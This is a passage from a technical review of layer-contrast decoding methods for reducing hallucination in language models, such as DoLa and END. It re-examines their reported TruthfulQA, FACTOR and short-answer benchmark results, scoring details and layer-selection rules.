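When a model samples its tokens, the filter can improve results by itself because it removes unlikely ones. Some of the gains from contrastive methods in models that describe images may therefore come from the filter. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) applied the filter without contrast and found a gain of about 2.5% on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture. Several full contrastive methods gained about as much. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) tested contrastive methods with the filter removed. With plain sampling, 51.3% of descriptions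 mentioned an absent object. One contrastive method lowered this to 48.0% with the filter but raised it slightly, to 51.9%, without it. The paper's own method lowered it to 45.0% with the filter and 46.5% without it, so the filter does not explain every such result.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) controls for this problem by comparing greedy decoding, plain sampling, filtered sampling and the full method. The objection doesn't apply to most of DoLa's results for written answers, because Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding there. The top token always passes the filter, so filtering alone wouldn't change the output. The objection does apply to their chatbot test, where the models sampled their replies and GPT-4 preferred the ones written with DoLa.

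### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA. The table shows each model's scores in per cent, first with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa. The last two columns come from the open-ended form of TruthfulQA.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | True and informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
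| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The main result was a gain of 12 to 17 points in the share of answers that were both true and informative. The paper's text reports gains of 2 to 4 points on FACTOR, but the gains in its table range from 0.2 to 3.7, and half are below 2. On MC1, only the smallest model improved clearly. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points, or about five of the 817 questions, and the 33-billion-parameter model lost 1.2. Chuang and colleagues attribute the loss to MC1 being a winner-takes-all measure, which fluctuates more than the others.

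Some of the gain on open-ended questions came from answering more often. DoLa removed most of the 33-billion-parameter model's refusals, which count as true, so the share of its answers judged true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Assuming refusals never count as informative, the share of its attempted answers that were both true and informative barely changed, from 51% to 53%. Answering many more questions at the same accuracy is useful, but it doesn't show better recall on a given question. The 7-billion-parameter model rarely refused, and the same share rose from 28% to 41%, so fewer refusals cannot explain that gain.

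Individual answers show both effects. When the 33-billion-parameter model was asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, ordinary decoding produced the popular but wrong "July 4, 1776", and DoLa produced the correct "August 2, 1776". When it was asked about the effects of red shoes, ordinary decoding produced a "no comment" response, while DoLa produced the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the grader marked as false.

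The subtraction amplifies whatever the stronger predictor does more of, which may be recalling facts or following instructions. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted the 33-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter one, the larger model refused to answer 62.7% of the questions. They suspect this happened because the prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and the larger model is better at following instructions.

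DoLa also helped with most reasoning tasks. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of inference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose by 1.3 to 2.8 points for the three larger models and fell by 0.3 for the smallest. DoLa also raised the share of true and informative answers from 26.6% to 46.0% for MPT-7B, a model from another family that is similar in size to the smallest LLaMA.

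Decoding with DoLa took 1% to 8% longer in the original experiments, but later measurements found larger slowdowns. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found that DoLa took 24% longer on LLaMA-7B. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, recorded a drop from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second.

### The missing softmax

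The large MC2 gains depend partly on a detail of the scoring. For the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, and only there, Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax because the scores were better without it. They don't explain why. These are their results for LLaMA-7B:

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
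| DoLa without softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

Omitting the softmax accounts for half of the MC2 gain and about a third of the MC3 gain, but almost none of the MC1 gain.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which found little or no benefit from DoLa on most newer models, traces the effect in this test to the length of the answers. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Ordinary scores are log-probabilities, which are never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total. DoLa instead scores each token with a log ratio, which can be positive. Da Silva and colleagues found that these scores were positive in this test, so each extra token raised the total, which helps whenever the right answer is the longest.

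They confirmed this by leaving out the earlier layers. They shifted the final layer's logits so that all were positive, added a constant, and scored the answers without a softmax. The TruthfulQA scores rose when they added a positive constant and fell when they subtracted one, and a constant of 20 gave the largest gain. A length bonus can therefore produce an improvement like DoLa's without using any disagreement between layers.

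A flat earlier layer would create such a bonus. Dividing by a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens adds $\ln 32{,}000$, about 10.4, to every token's score, so a ten-token answer would gain about 104 and a five-token answer about 52. The softmax cancels this constant and so removes the bonus. A result in the original paper fits this account. Without the softmax, contrasting LLaMA-7B with only layer 0, the word embedding, gave an MC2 of 61.7, close to the full method's 63.8. Layer 0 has no information about earlier words, so it can hardly supply the "plausible but less factual" prediction that Chuang and colleagues say the method needs.

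The filter is another reason to doubt this test. With the softmax in place, Da Silva and colleagues measured an MC1 of 31.8% for LLaMA-7B without the filter and 25.5% with the usual threshold of 0.1, compared with 26% for ordinary decoding. The filter suits generating text better than scoring supplied answers. A true answer may contain a word to which the model assigns a low probability, and Chuang and colleagues give such a word a score of −1,000, which outweighs the scores of all the other words in the answer.

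Da Silva and colleagues' three scores without the filter all match the DoLa with softmax row in the table above. The original paper gives a filter threshold of 0.1, so either the two teams treated excluded tokens differently or the published scores come from a run without the filter. The MC1 gain of about 6 points remains after correcting for length, but in the later test it appeared only with the filter off.

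### Choosing the layer

DoLa selects the layer that differs most from the final one because Chuang and colleagues reason that the model must have changed its prediction substantially after that layer. They compared this rule with using one fixed layer, chosen on a validation set, for every token. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, the fixed layer did better on all three measures, with an MC3 of 40.0 against 32.1. The 13-billion-parameter model also had a better MC3 with a fixed layer (38.4 against 34.8). The difference was small for the two larger models, whose MC1 scores were worse with a fixed layer.

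The best fixed layer to contrast with the final layer was layer 30 of 32 for LLaMA-7B and layer 38 of 40 for the 13-billion-parameter model. These are the last layers DoLa can use, and their predictions are usually the closest to the final one. In these two models, contrasting with a layer whose prediction usually differs little from the final one worked better than contrasting with the layer whose prediction differs most.

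Chuang and colleagues also tested randomly chosen layers on FACTOR. The table lists accuracy in per cent on the news part, then on the Wikipedia part.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Random layers | Fixed layer | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.3 / 58.6 | 60.0 / 59.6 | 62.5 / 62.7 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| 13B | 61.1 / 62.6 | 53.8 / 54.8 | 63.6 / 65.8 | 62.5 / 66.2 |
| 33B | 63.8 / 69.5 | 61.4 / 66.1 | 66.2 / 71.3 | 65.4 / 70.3 |
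| 65B | 63.6 / 72.2 | 62.1 / 67.2 | 67.5 / 73.5 | 66.2 / 72.4 |

Choosing layers at random did worse than ordinary decoding in six of the eight comparisons, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that selecting by divergence is essential. But a fixed layer beat the divergence rule in seven of the eight, so the results don't show that divergence finds a good layer, only that a poor choice does harm. Random selection also switches layers from token to token, which may itself add noise.

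The evidence for the divergence rule is stronger on reasoning tasks, where it beat the fixed layer in all four comparisons on StrategyQA and three of four on GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues prefer it mainly because it is robust and needs less tuning. The best fixed layer for LLaMA-7B was layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K and layer 2 on another. Finding a fixed layer takes 16 to 40 validation runs, while choosing a range of layers for DoLa takes 2 to 4.

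In practice, the divergence rule often picks the lowest layer in its range, so the choice of range largely determines the layer. Sakai and colleagues found that for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, the rule picked layer 16, the lowest in the range, in more than 80% of cases. Yu and colleagues found that on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it almost always picked the lowest layer, whether the range began at 16 or at 0 and whether or not the token concerned a fact.

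The early layer that DoLa contrasts with the final layer may contribute little. Yu and colleagues measured the average entropy of both layers' next-token distributions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. It was 11.75 nats for the early layer and 1.37 for the final layer, while a uniform distribution over the model's vocabulary would have about 11.76. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was among the final layer's top 25. Dividing by the early layer's nearly flat distribution leaves the final layer's ranking almost unchanged, so DoLa comes close to ordinary decoding in this model.

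Other rules for picking the layer do about as well as DoLa's. Sakai and colleagues kept the rest of DoLa but chose the layer by its attention weights. One of their rules picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. On LLaMA-7B, it mostly picked layers 22 to 30 and reached an MC3 of 36.5 on TruthfulQA, compared with 30.5 for DoLa in the same tests, though DoLa was slightly ahead on MC1. Another rule picks the layer with the most spread-out attention. On FACTOR, the two rules differed by at most 0.6 points across the four LLaMA models and both were close to DoLa, so the exact rule seems to matter very little on that test once the range of layers is set.

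### Different ranges for different tests

The best range of layers depends on the test. For every size of LLaMA, validation chose the highest range for TruthfulQA and the lowest for FACTOR and GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues explain the difference between TruthfulQA and FACTOR by the length of the answers. TruthfulQA's options are short and consist mostly of the key fact, so they benefit from a contrast with the upper layers, where predictions of facts are still changing. FACTOR's options are long sentences full of words that need no such contrast, so a lower layer is safer. For reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, the researchers suggest that lower layers work because those layers lack reasoning ability, so subtracting them does not remove any reasoning.

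The explanation fits LLaMA, but the pattern does not hold for all models. Sakai and colleagues used validation to repeat the selection for Llama-3.1-8B and chose the lower half of the layers for TruthfulQA and the upper half for FACTOR, the reverse of the original result. For Mistral-7B, they chose the lower half for both. Option length does not vary by model, so it cannot fully explain which half is chosen.

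A low range also fits poorly with the method's rationale, which is to isolate knowledge added in the upper layers. In the CoNLL-2003 check, layer 0 differed most from the final layer for three-quarters of ordinary tokens, so with a range that starts at 0, DoLa will often compare the final prediction with one made from a word embedding. This contrast may still help, but by reducing the scores of tokens that commonly follow the current word.

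DoLa made GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 335 million parameters, much worse. Accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on the news part of FACTOR and from 31.6% to 20.9% on the Wikipedia part, both below the 25% expected from guessing. MC3 on TruthfulQA fell from 20.0 to 16.4. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ in useful ways. This would be a problem for the log ratio, because when two layers predict nearly the same thing, all the ratios are close to 1 and small fluctuations determine how DoLa ranks the tokens that pass the filter. That ranking replaces the final layer's, which had been right more often than chance.

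## How does cross-layer entropy reweight the final prediction?

DoLa ranks the tokens that pass its filter by how much their probability grew between an earlier layer and the final one, ignoring the final layer's own ranking. Wu and colleagues published a different method, END (cross-layer Entropy eNhanced Decoding), in the 2025 Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. END starts from the final probability and reduces it more for some candidates than for others. It also doesn't rely on a single comparison layer. Wu and colleagues argue that candidates at the same step rise at different layers, so DoLa's one layer cannot suit them all.

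### The rule

END needs no training. For each new token, it takes these steps:

1. Run the model once and read each candidate's probability at a set $S$ of layers, from the middle of the model upwards.
2. Keep the candidates that pass the plausibility filter.
3. Compute each candidate's cross-layer entropy $E(v)$, which is low when its probability is concentrated in few layers.
4. Multiply its final probability by $e^{-\lambda E(v)}$ and choose a token from the adjusted values.

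The adjusted value is therefore

$$\tilde p(v)=p_L(v)\,e^{-\lambda E(v)}.$$

END subtracts $\lambda E(v)$ from each candidate's logit. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary decoding.

The rule is easier to understand if the entropy is converted into a number of layers. A candidate whose probability is spread evenly over $k$ layers has an entropy of $\ln k$, and $e^{\ln k}=k$. So $n(v)=e^{E(v)}$ is the effective number of layers, meaning the number over which an even spread would have the same entropy. The rule becomes

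$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p_L(v)}{n(v)^{\lambda}}.$$

END divides each final probability by the candidate's effective number of layers, raised to the power $\lambda$. This number ranges from 1, when all of the candidate's probability is in one layer, to $|S|$, the number of layers considered, when its probability is the same in every layer. The ratio between two candidates' probabilities can therefore change by at most a factor of $|S|^\lambda$.

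With 16 layers, reweighting can raise one candidate's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of 2 at $\lambda = 0.25$, 16 at $\lambda = 1$ and 4,096 at $\lambda = 3$. Wu and colleagues use values from 0.25 to 0.5 for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and from 1 to 3 for longer answers. At 0.25, a candidate with less than half the leader's final probability cannot overtake it. At 3, the limit is so high that the filter usually determines which candidates can win.

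### The three candidates

The earlier example had three candidates and four layers. Candidate A stayed near 0.4 throughout, B rose from 0.001 to 0.35, and C had half of B's probability at every layer. These are their values after END's adjustment:

| Candidate | Final probability | Effective layers | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 3.98 | 0.283 | 0.101 | 0.006 |
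| B | 0.350 | 1.89 | 0.298 | 0.185 | 0.052 |
| C | 0.175 | 1.89 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.026 |

Ordinary greedy decoding chooses A, but END chooses B at all three strengths. In general, a candidate $b$ with the lower entropy overtakes $a$ when

$$\lambda>\frac{\ln p_L(a)-\ln p_L(b)}{E(a)-E(b)}.$$

For A and B, this is 0.134 divided by 0.744, so their order flips at $\lambda = 0.18$. C overtakes A at $\lambda = 1.11$. At $\lambda = 3$, C is about four times as likely as A, although A's final probability before reweighting was more than twice C's.

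B remains twice as likely as C at every strength, whereas DoLa gave them the same score. This helps if B is the right name but hurts if C is.

END can also widen a lead when the earlier layers don't distinguish the candidates, because the final probability affects the score both directly and through the entropy. Suppose two candidates have identical probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10 at the first three layers, then end at 0.35 and 0.175. The first has a larger share of its total in the last layer, so its effective number of layers is 1.89, compared with 2.24 for the second. Its lead grows from a factor of 2 to 2.4 at $\lambda = 1$ and 3.3 at $\lambda = 3$.

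This may partly explain why the most probable candidates usually also have low cross-layer entropy, which Wu and colleagues illustrate with the first token of an answer about the biggest airline in the United States. They take this as a sign that END rarely changes a prediction that is already correct. END does keep the top candidate at such steps, but it would also keep a wrong one whose probability rose steeply across the layers.

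### Overturning a confident answer

How far END can correct a confident error depends on the filter's threshold, which Wu and colleagues set between 0.001 and 0.1. If "1987" has a probability of 0.95 and the correct "1986" has 0.02, a threshold of 0.1 removes "1986", as it does in DoLa, but a threshold of 0.001 keeps it. With $\lambda = 3$, "1986" then wins if the effective number of layers for "1987" is more than 3.6 times that for "1986", for example eight layers compared with two.

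The same settings would let a wrong year displace a correct one that had been probable since the middle layers. In Jiang and colleagues' logit lens readings, wrong tokens tended to appear later than correct ones, and END would do harm in that situation. A strong $\lambda$ with a low threshold is therefore safe only if candidates that grow steeply in the late layers tend to be true.

Wu and colleagues say they use the filter for efficiency. Computing an entropy for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary at every step would be slow. They describe the filter as a tool for open-ended generation, which suggests they left it out when scoring supplied answers. If so, END avoids a problem with DoLa, which gives an unlikely word in a true answer a score of −1,000.

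### Gaps in the published description

The entropy formula in the preprint lacks its minus sign. Implemented as printed, END would multiply the final probability by $n(v)^\lambda$ instead of dividing by it. At $\lambda = 1$, A would get 1.59 and B 0.66, so the flat candidate would extend its lead. This is almost certainly a misprint, because in Wu and colleagues' own example END suppresses a flat candidate and promotes a steep one.

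It is less clear how END treats tokens that fail the filter. Wu and colleagues say that these tokens keep their original logits, whereas DoLa rules them out. END's factor is never above 1, so it can only lower the scores of tokens that pass the filter, while the scores of those that fail stay the same.

Suppose the model gives an ordinary word such as "of" a probability of 0.95 at each of four layers. With $\lambda = 3$, END divides 0.95 by 64 and gets 0.015. A token with a final probability of 0.03, which the filter had ruled out as implausible, now has the highest value. The effect would be worst on easy words, because they settle early and so have flat curves.

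If the program worked this way, its answers would probably contain odd words in the middle of simple phrases. The answers that Wu and colleagues print are fluent, so the program may have excluded the filtered tokens, as DoLa does. Excluding them would remove the problem without changing the order of the remaining candidates. Anyone reproducing the results should check both the sign and the filter in the released code.

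The set of layers is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues divide the model into ranges and choose one, as DoLa does. Das and colleagues also borrow this scheme, using two to four ranges depending on the model's size. In a 32-layer model, the upper range has 16 layers, but DoLa uses only the eight even-numbered ones. A diagram of END shows five layers: 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. At $\lambda = 3$, the largest possible relative change is 4,096 with 16 layers, 512 with eight and 125 with five.

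The diagram includes the final layer, whereas DoLa's ranges leave it out. This choice can reverse how END treats a candidate token. For example, a token might appear only at the very end, with a probability of 0.001 at three earlier layers and 0.35 at the last. With the last layer included, its effective number of layers is 1.06, almost the minimum, so END would barely penalise it. Without the last layer, the remaining values are equal and the number is 3, the maximum, so END would penalise it as heavily as possible.

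The adjusted values no longer sum to one. This does not affect greedy decoding, which only picks the highest value, but it can affect the scoring of supplied answers. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' adjusted log-probabilities. Without rescaling, each token can lower that sum by up to $\lambda\ln|S|$, or 1.39 nats at $\lambda = 0.5$ with 16 layers, so longer answers would lose more. Wu and colleagues do not mention any rescaling.

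### Whether names rise more steeply

END depends on the claim that candidates needing factual knowledge have lower cross-layer entropy than other candidates. The evidence is the "Sun Yat-sen" example, for which Wu and colleagues list values for 13 candidates at layers 16 to 30. They call these values probabilities, but some are negative and one reaches 12, so they must be logits.

Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit at a layer by the same total, so if one token's logit rises more than another's between two layers, its probability grows by a larger factor. The table lists the six candidates that Wu and colleagues count as factual, with two ordinary words for comparison.

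| Candidate | Logit at layer 16 | Layer 28 | Layer 30 | Rise from layer 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | −0.19 | 9.7 | 12 | 12.2 |
| The | 1.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Ma | 0.02 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Dr | −0.01 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| I | 1.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Li | −0.37 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Lin | −0.15 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chen | −0.15 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

"Sun" rose most, but "The" rose more than the other five factual candidates. (Two candidates appear as "The", and this is the more probable one.) Most of the growth of "The" relative to the names came very late. At layer 28, it was about half as likely as "Li", and at layer 30 it was 27 times as likely. The names made more of their gains earlier. Between layers 20 and 24, the logit of "Li" rose from 0.21 to 3.9, while that of "The" rose from 2.9 to 3.6.

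A late, steep rise produces a low cross-layer entropy, so END may well have favoured this "The" over "Li", though the exact entropies also depend on the rest of the vocabulary, which the figure leaves out. The numbers do not show that names as a group rise more sharply than ordinary words, even in the example Wu and colleagues chose to motivate the method. "Sun" had the highest logit of the 13 from layer 24 on, so ordinary decoding would have been enough here.

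### Results on TruthfulQA

Wu and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, a version trained for conversation. They compared END with ordinary greedy decoding, DoLa and activation decoding, which uses entropy over the prompt's tokens. The table gives TruthfulQA scores in per cent. The first four columns are for open-ended answers.

| Method | True | Informative | Both | Refusals | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
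|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 58.4 | 80.5 | 39.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 50.6 | 24.4 |
| DoLa | 61.9 | 86.5 | 49.0 | 14.0 | 33.7 | 50.5 | 24.6 |
| Activation decoding | 55.1 | 90.5 | 46.0 | 9.7 | 33.0 | 51.4 | 25.2 |
| END | 66.7 | 94.1 | 61.2 | 5.5 | 34.4 | 51.4 | 25.2 |

END raised the share of true answers by 8 points and the share that were both true and informative by 22 points. The multiple-choice gains were below 1 point. The 0.9-point gain on MC1 amounts to about seven of 817 questions, and END tied with activation decoding on MC2 and MC3.

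If refusals never count as informative, about a third of the open-ended gain came from the model refusing less often. On that assumption, 49% of the answers it attempted with ordinary decoding were both true and informative. If END had only reduced refusals, without changing that rate, the share of all answers that were both would have risen from 39% to about 47%. It rose to 61% because the rate for attempted answers also increased, to 65%.

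The pattern holds for four other models. Each cell in the table shows the score with ordinary decoding, then with END. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | True | Both true and informative | Refusals | Both, as a share of attempted answers | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 58.4 → 66.7 | 39.4 → 61.2 | 20.3 → 5.5 | 49 → 65 | 33.5 → 34.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 60.5 → 66.6 | 47.4 → 63.0 | 13.6 → 2.6 | 55 → 65 | 35.3 → 35.4 |
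| Llama-2-70B-chat | 63.7 → 69.2 | 37.7 → 62.6 | 26.8 → 7.2 | 52 → 67 | 37.3 → 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 70.3 → 76.9 | 51.2 → 74.1 | 26.1 → 5.3 | 69 → 78 | 48.7 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 73.6 → 70.8 | 40.8 → 62.1 | 34.2 → 8.6 | 62 → 68 | 42.8 → 42.8 |

Qwen-2's results show why the measures need to be separated. With END, its share of true answers fell by almost 3 points, while the share that were both true and informative rose by 21. With ordinary decoding, Qwen-2 refused a third of the questions, and every refusal counted as true. With END, it attempted most of them and got many right, but the share of false answers rose from 26% to 29%. This makes END slightly worse for someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

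The 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest share of true and informative answers, 37.7%. That figure comes from ordinary decoding, and END changed this model's score more than any other Llama model's. The results therefore don't support Wu and colleagues' explanation that the share was low because the model's predictions are robust and hard for END to change.

With END, the three Llama models all scored between 61% and 63% on TruthfulQA. A model ten times as large presumably stores more facts for END to bring out, but TruthfulQA is a poor test of this. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), who introduced the questions in *TruthfulQA*, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful because they had learned popular misconceptions better.

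The truth and information scores come from fine-tuned language models. Earlier work used Curie, but OpenAI no longer supported fine-tuning it, so Wu and colleagues used Davinci-002 and re-ran the open-ended baselines. Their scores are therefore comparable with one another but not with those in the DoLa paper. The paper doesn't report checking the judge's scores against human ratings, which matters because END also changes the style of the answers.

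### Fewer refusals

Wu and colleagues suggest that END suppresses probable candidates that don't depend on facts, which leaves more probability for those that do. For refusals, the explanation would be that "I have no comment" is a stock phrase, predictable from the middle layers, so its probability stays flat across the layers that follow. Lowering the probability of its first token is enough to prevent the whole phrase.

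This explanation is plausible, but Wu and colleagues give no cross-layer entropies for refusals. The only relevant figures are for "I" in the "Sun Yat-sen" example, and they count against the explanation. The logit of "I" rose by 7.6 between layers 16 and 30, more than the logits of "Li", "Lin" and "Chen". But the model answered that question, so "I" may behave differently when a refusal is likely.

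A simple control would be to run ordinary decoding with the refusal phrase blocked and compare its answers with END's on the same questions. If the blocked version also reached 60%, the entropy would be an unnecessarily complicated way to prevent refusals. Wu and colleagues don't report this test, compare END with a penalty that ignores the layers, or show how the scores vary with $\lambda$ or the set of layers.

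### Four example answers

Wu and colleagues print the answers to four TruthfulQA questions, including one about whom you would see if you physically travelled to 123 Sesame Street. Ordinary decoding produced the answer that you would see the show's characters, and DoLa's answer listed several of them, including Elmo and Big Bird. END produced the correct answer, that nobody would be there because the address is fictional.

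The correction began at the third word, an ordinary word rather than a name, where ordinary decoding has "physically" and END has "traveled". END then continues with "you would", and ordinary decoding with "you will". The past tense may have led the model to treat the trip as imaginary. Reweighting ordinary words can therefore change whether an answer is true, which the explanation based on factual tokens does not cover.

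In the moon-landing example, both answers are correct, but the one produced with END also mentions that the landing was part of the Apollo 11 mission. Wu and colleagues say that END adds such names, dates and places even when they do not determine whether the answer is correct. They suggest that the extra facts may also help the model reason towards a true answer, much as writing out its steps does, but they do not test this.

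Extra detail also gives a model more chances to be wrong. Ordinary decoding and DoLa both produced refusals to the question about a carp that swims up a waterfall on the Yellow River. END's answer was that the fish would most likely die from a drop in water pressure at the top of the fall. Wu and colleagues call this answer reasonable and truthful but offer no support for it.

The last question asks what Richard Nixon was referring to when he said he was not a crook. END's answer links the remark to Watergate and includes a date in November 1973, the name of Nixon's chief of staff and the address of the break-in. Wu and colleagues count this answer as correct. According to Today in CLH's *President Nixon*, an entry in a calendar of civil liberties history, people often connect the remark with Watergate, but it concerned allegations about Nixon's personal finances. Ordinary decoding and DoLa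 also linked it to Watergate, and DoLa dated it to 1977, three years after Nixon resigned.

END's version has the most knowledge-bearing tokens of the three and repeats the misconception in the most detail. A judge that favours specific answers could easily prefer it.

### Choosing between supplied answers

Multiple-choice tests fix the wording of the answers and leave no room for refusals, so they test more directly whether END ranks true statements above false ones. Its gains on these tests are small for every model. On MC1, the number of correct answers rose by about seven for the smallest Llama, one for the middle one, two for the largest and two for Mistral. It did not change for Qwen-2.

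The small $\lambda$ may be part of the reason. With 16 layers and $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.5, END can change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by at most a factor of 2 to 4. But Wu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ based on results, which suggests that a stronger adjustment did not help. That makes it harder to attribute the much larger open-ended gains to better recognition of true tokens.

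TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice options also have weaknesses. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, introduces a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. The incorrect answer states the relevant misconception and, where possible, matches the correct answer in format and length. That version would suit END better, because a method that penalises every token can gain or lose from differences in length alone.

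END was slightly more accurate than ordinary decoding on all three parts of FACTOR, which tests whether a model can recognise the true continuation of a passage. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Expert | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 64.8 | 64.7 | 57.0 |
| DoLa | 47.9 | 61.7 | 56.6 |
| Activation decoding | 58.5 | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| END | 66.5 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

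END's largest gain on FACTOR appears to be 1.7 points, on the expert part. All four scores for that part are consistent with a set of 236 questions, and if that is the size, the gain is four questions. DoLa and activation decoding each did worse than ordinary decoding on at least two parts, and DoLa lost 17 points on the expert part. END's clearest advantage on FACTOR is that it didn't lower scores, as expected from such a weak adjustment.

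Wu and colleagues suggest that FACTOR requires knowledge the model lacks, and that its long sentences contain many words that require no knowledge. The second reason would affect any method that adjusts every token, because the adjustments to a few altered words must outweigh those to all the other words.

### Short answers

The gains on the two short-answer tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, fall between these. Exact match is nominally the share of answers identical to the reference, and F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

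| Test and measure | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Activation decoding | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 44.3 | 45.3 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 21.8 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 21.6 |

END gained 2.5 points in exact match on TriviaQA and 2.2 on Natural Questions, but it beat activation decoding by only 0.5 and 1.0 points. These gains are better evidence of improved recall than the open-ended TruthfulQA scores, because the questions have definite answers and no language model judges the answers.

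The exact-match figures need some caution because average F1 is lower than exact match in six of the eight pairs. Under the usual definitions this is impossible, since an answer identical to the reference has an F1 of 1. Exact match must therefore accept some answers that are not identical to the reference, perhaps any answer that contains it. Longer answers would then have more chances to match. On Natural Questions, END's gain is 2.2 points in exact match but only 1.2 in F1, which also penalises superfluous words. On TriviaQA, the gain is 2.5 points on both metrics.

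### Tuning, speed and failure on one model

Wu and colleagues chose the exact settings through validation runs on each benchmark. They don't say which questions they used in those runs or whether they excluded those questions from the final scores. If the questions overlapped, trying several values of $\lambda$, filter thresholds and sets of layers could produce a gain of seven questions by chance, but could hardly produce a gain of 22 points.

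Speed is less of a concern. In the reported measurements, END slowed the 7-billion-parameter Llama from 39.4 to 36.1 tokens per second, a drop of 8%. The drop was 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 6% for the largest. DoLa was slightly slower than END on all three models.

END failed on Mistral-Instruct-v0.1, though it did well on a later version of the model. Wu and colleagues say that it disrupted open-ended answers, but they give no scores or examples. They conclude that END needs a model whose original predictions are already reliable. They don't test this explanation, and too large a $\lambda$ or filtered tokens that kept their original scores could also disrupt text. A user cannot tell in advance whether a model is reliable enough.

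Even on a suitable model, Wu and colleagues expect END to help only with facts that the model has already learned. It cannot correct outdated knowledge or help a model recognise the limits of what it knows. They also acknowledge having no clear definition of a factual token and no theory of how strongly to apply the entropy in different situations. They choose the strength, $\lambda$, by trial, and their largest value is twelve times the smallest.

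## What other ways of using the layers have been tried?

DoLa and END both favour candidate tokens whose probability grows in the upper layers. Other researchers have measured that growth by choosing a different layer for comparison or by fitting a line through several layers. Some have instead examined the words of the prompt, or how a prediction changes when part of the model is disabled.

### Choosing the contrast layer by entropy

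Das and colleagues changed two parts of DoLa. DoLa chooses its earlier layer by comparing each candidate layer with the final one, and they considered this comparison unreliable when the final prediction is poor. They chose the layer by its own entropy instead. They also extended the trend of the last layers beyond the end of the model before contrasting the result with the earlier layer.

The entropy rule comes from their analysis of 100 prompts. They gave LLaMA-7B each question together with an answer, and measured entropy and divergence from the final layer over the answer's tokens. Entropy in the upper layers was steadier on TruthfulQA, which they took to mean that those layers were confident but wrong. They therefore expected the best contrast layer to be a high one with minimum entropy for such "open-ended" prompts, and one with maximum entropy for plainly factual prompts.

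The evidence that the layers were wrong is weak. Das and colleagues point out that stopping at layer 28 gives an MC1 of 21.3%, compared with 25.6% at the final layer. This shows that layer 28 is less accurate, but not that its entropy is low when its predictions are wrong. Showing that would require separate entropy curves for right and wrong predictions. The prompts also contained the answers, so the curves describe how the model processes supplied text, which may differ from how it generates its own.

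The method chooses between minimum and maximum entropy by test, not by question, using minimum entropy for all of TruthfulQA and maximum entropy for every other test. As with DoLa, contrast with a layer whose distribution is nearly flat hardly changes the final ranking of tokens. A layer with minimum entropy concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which the contrast then penalises.

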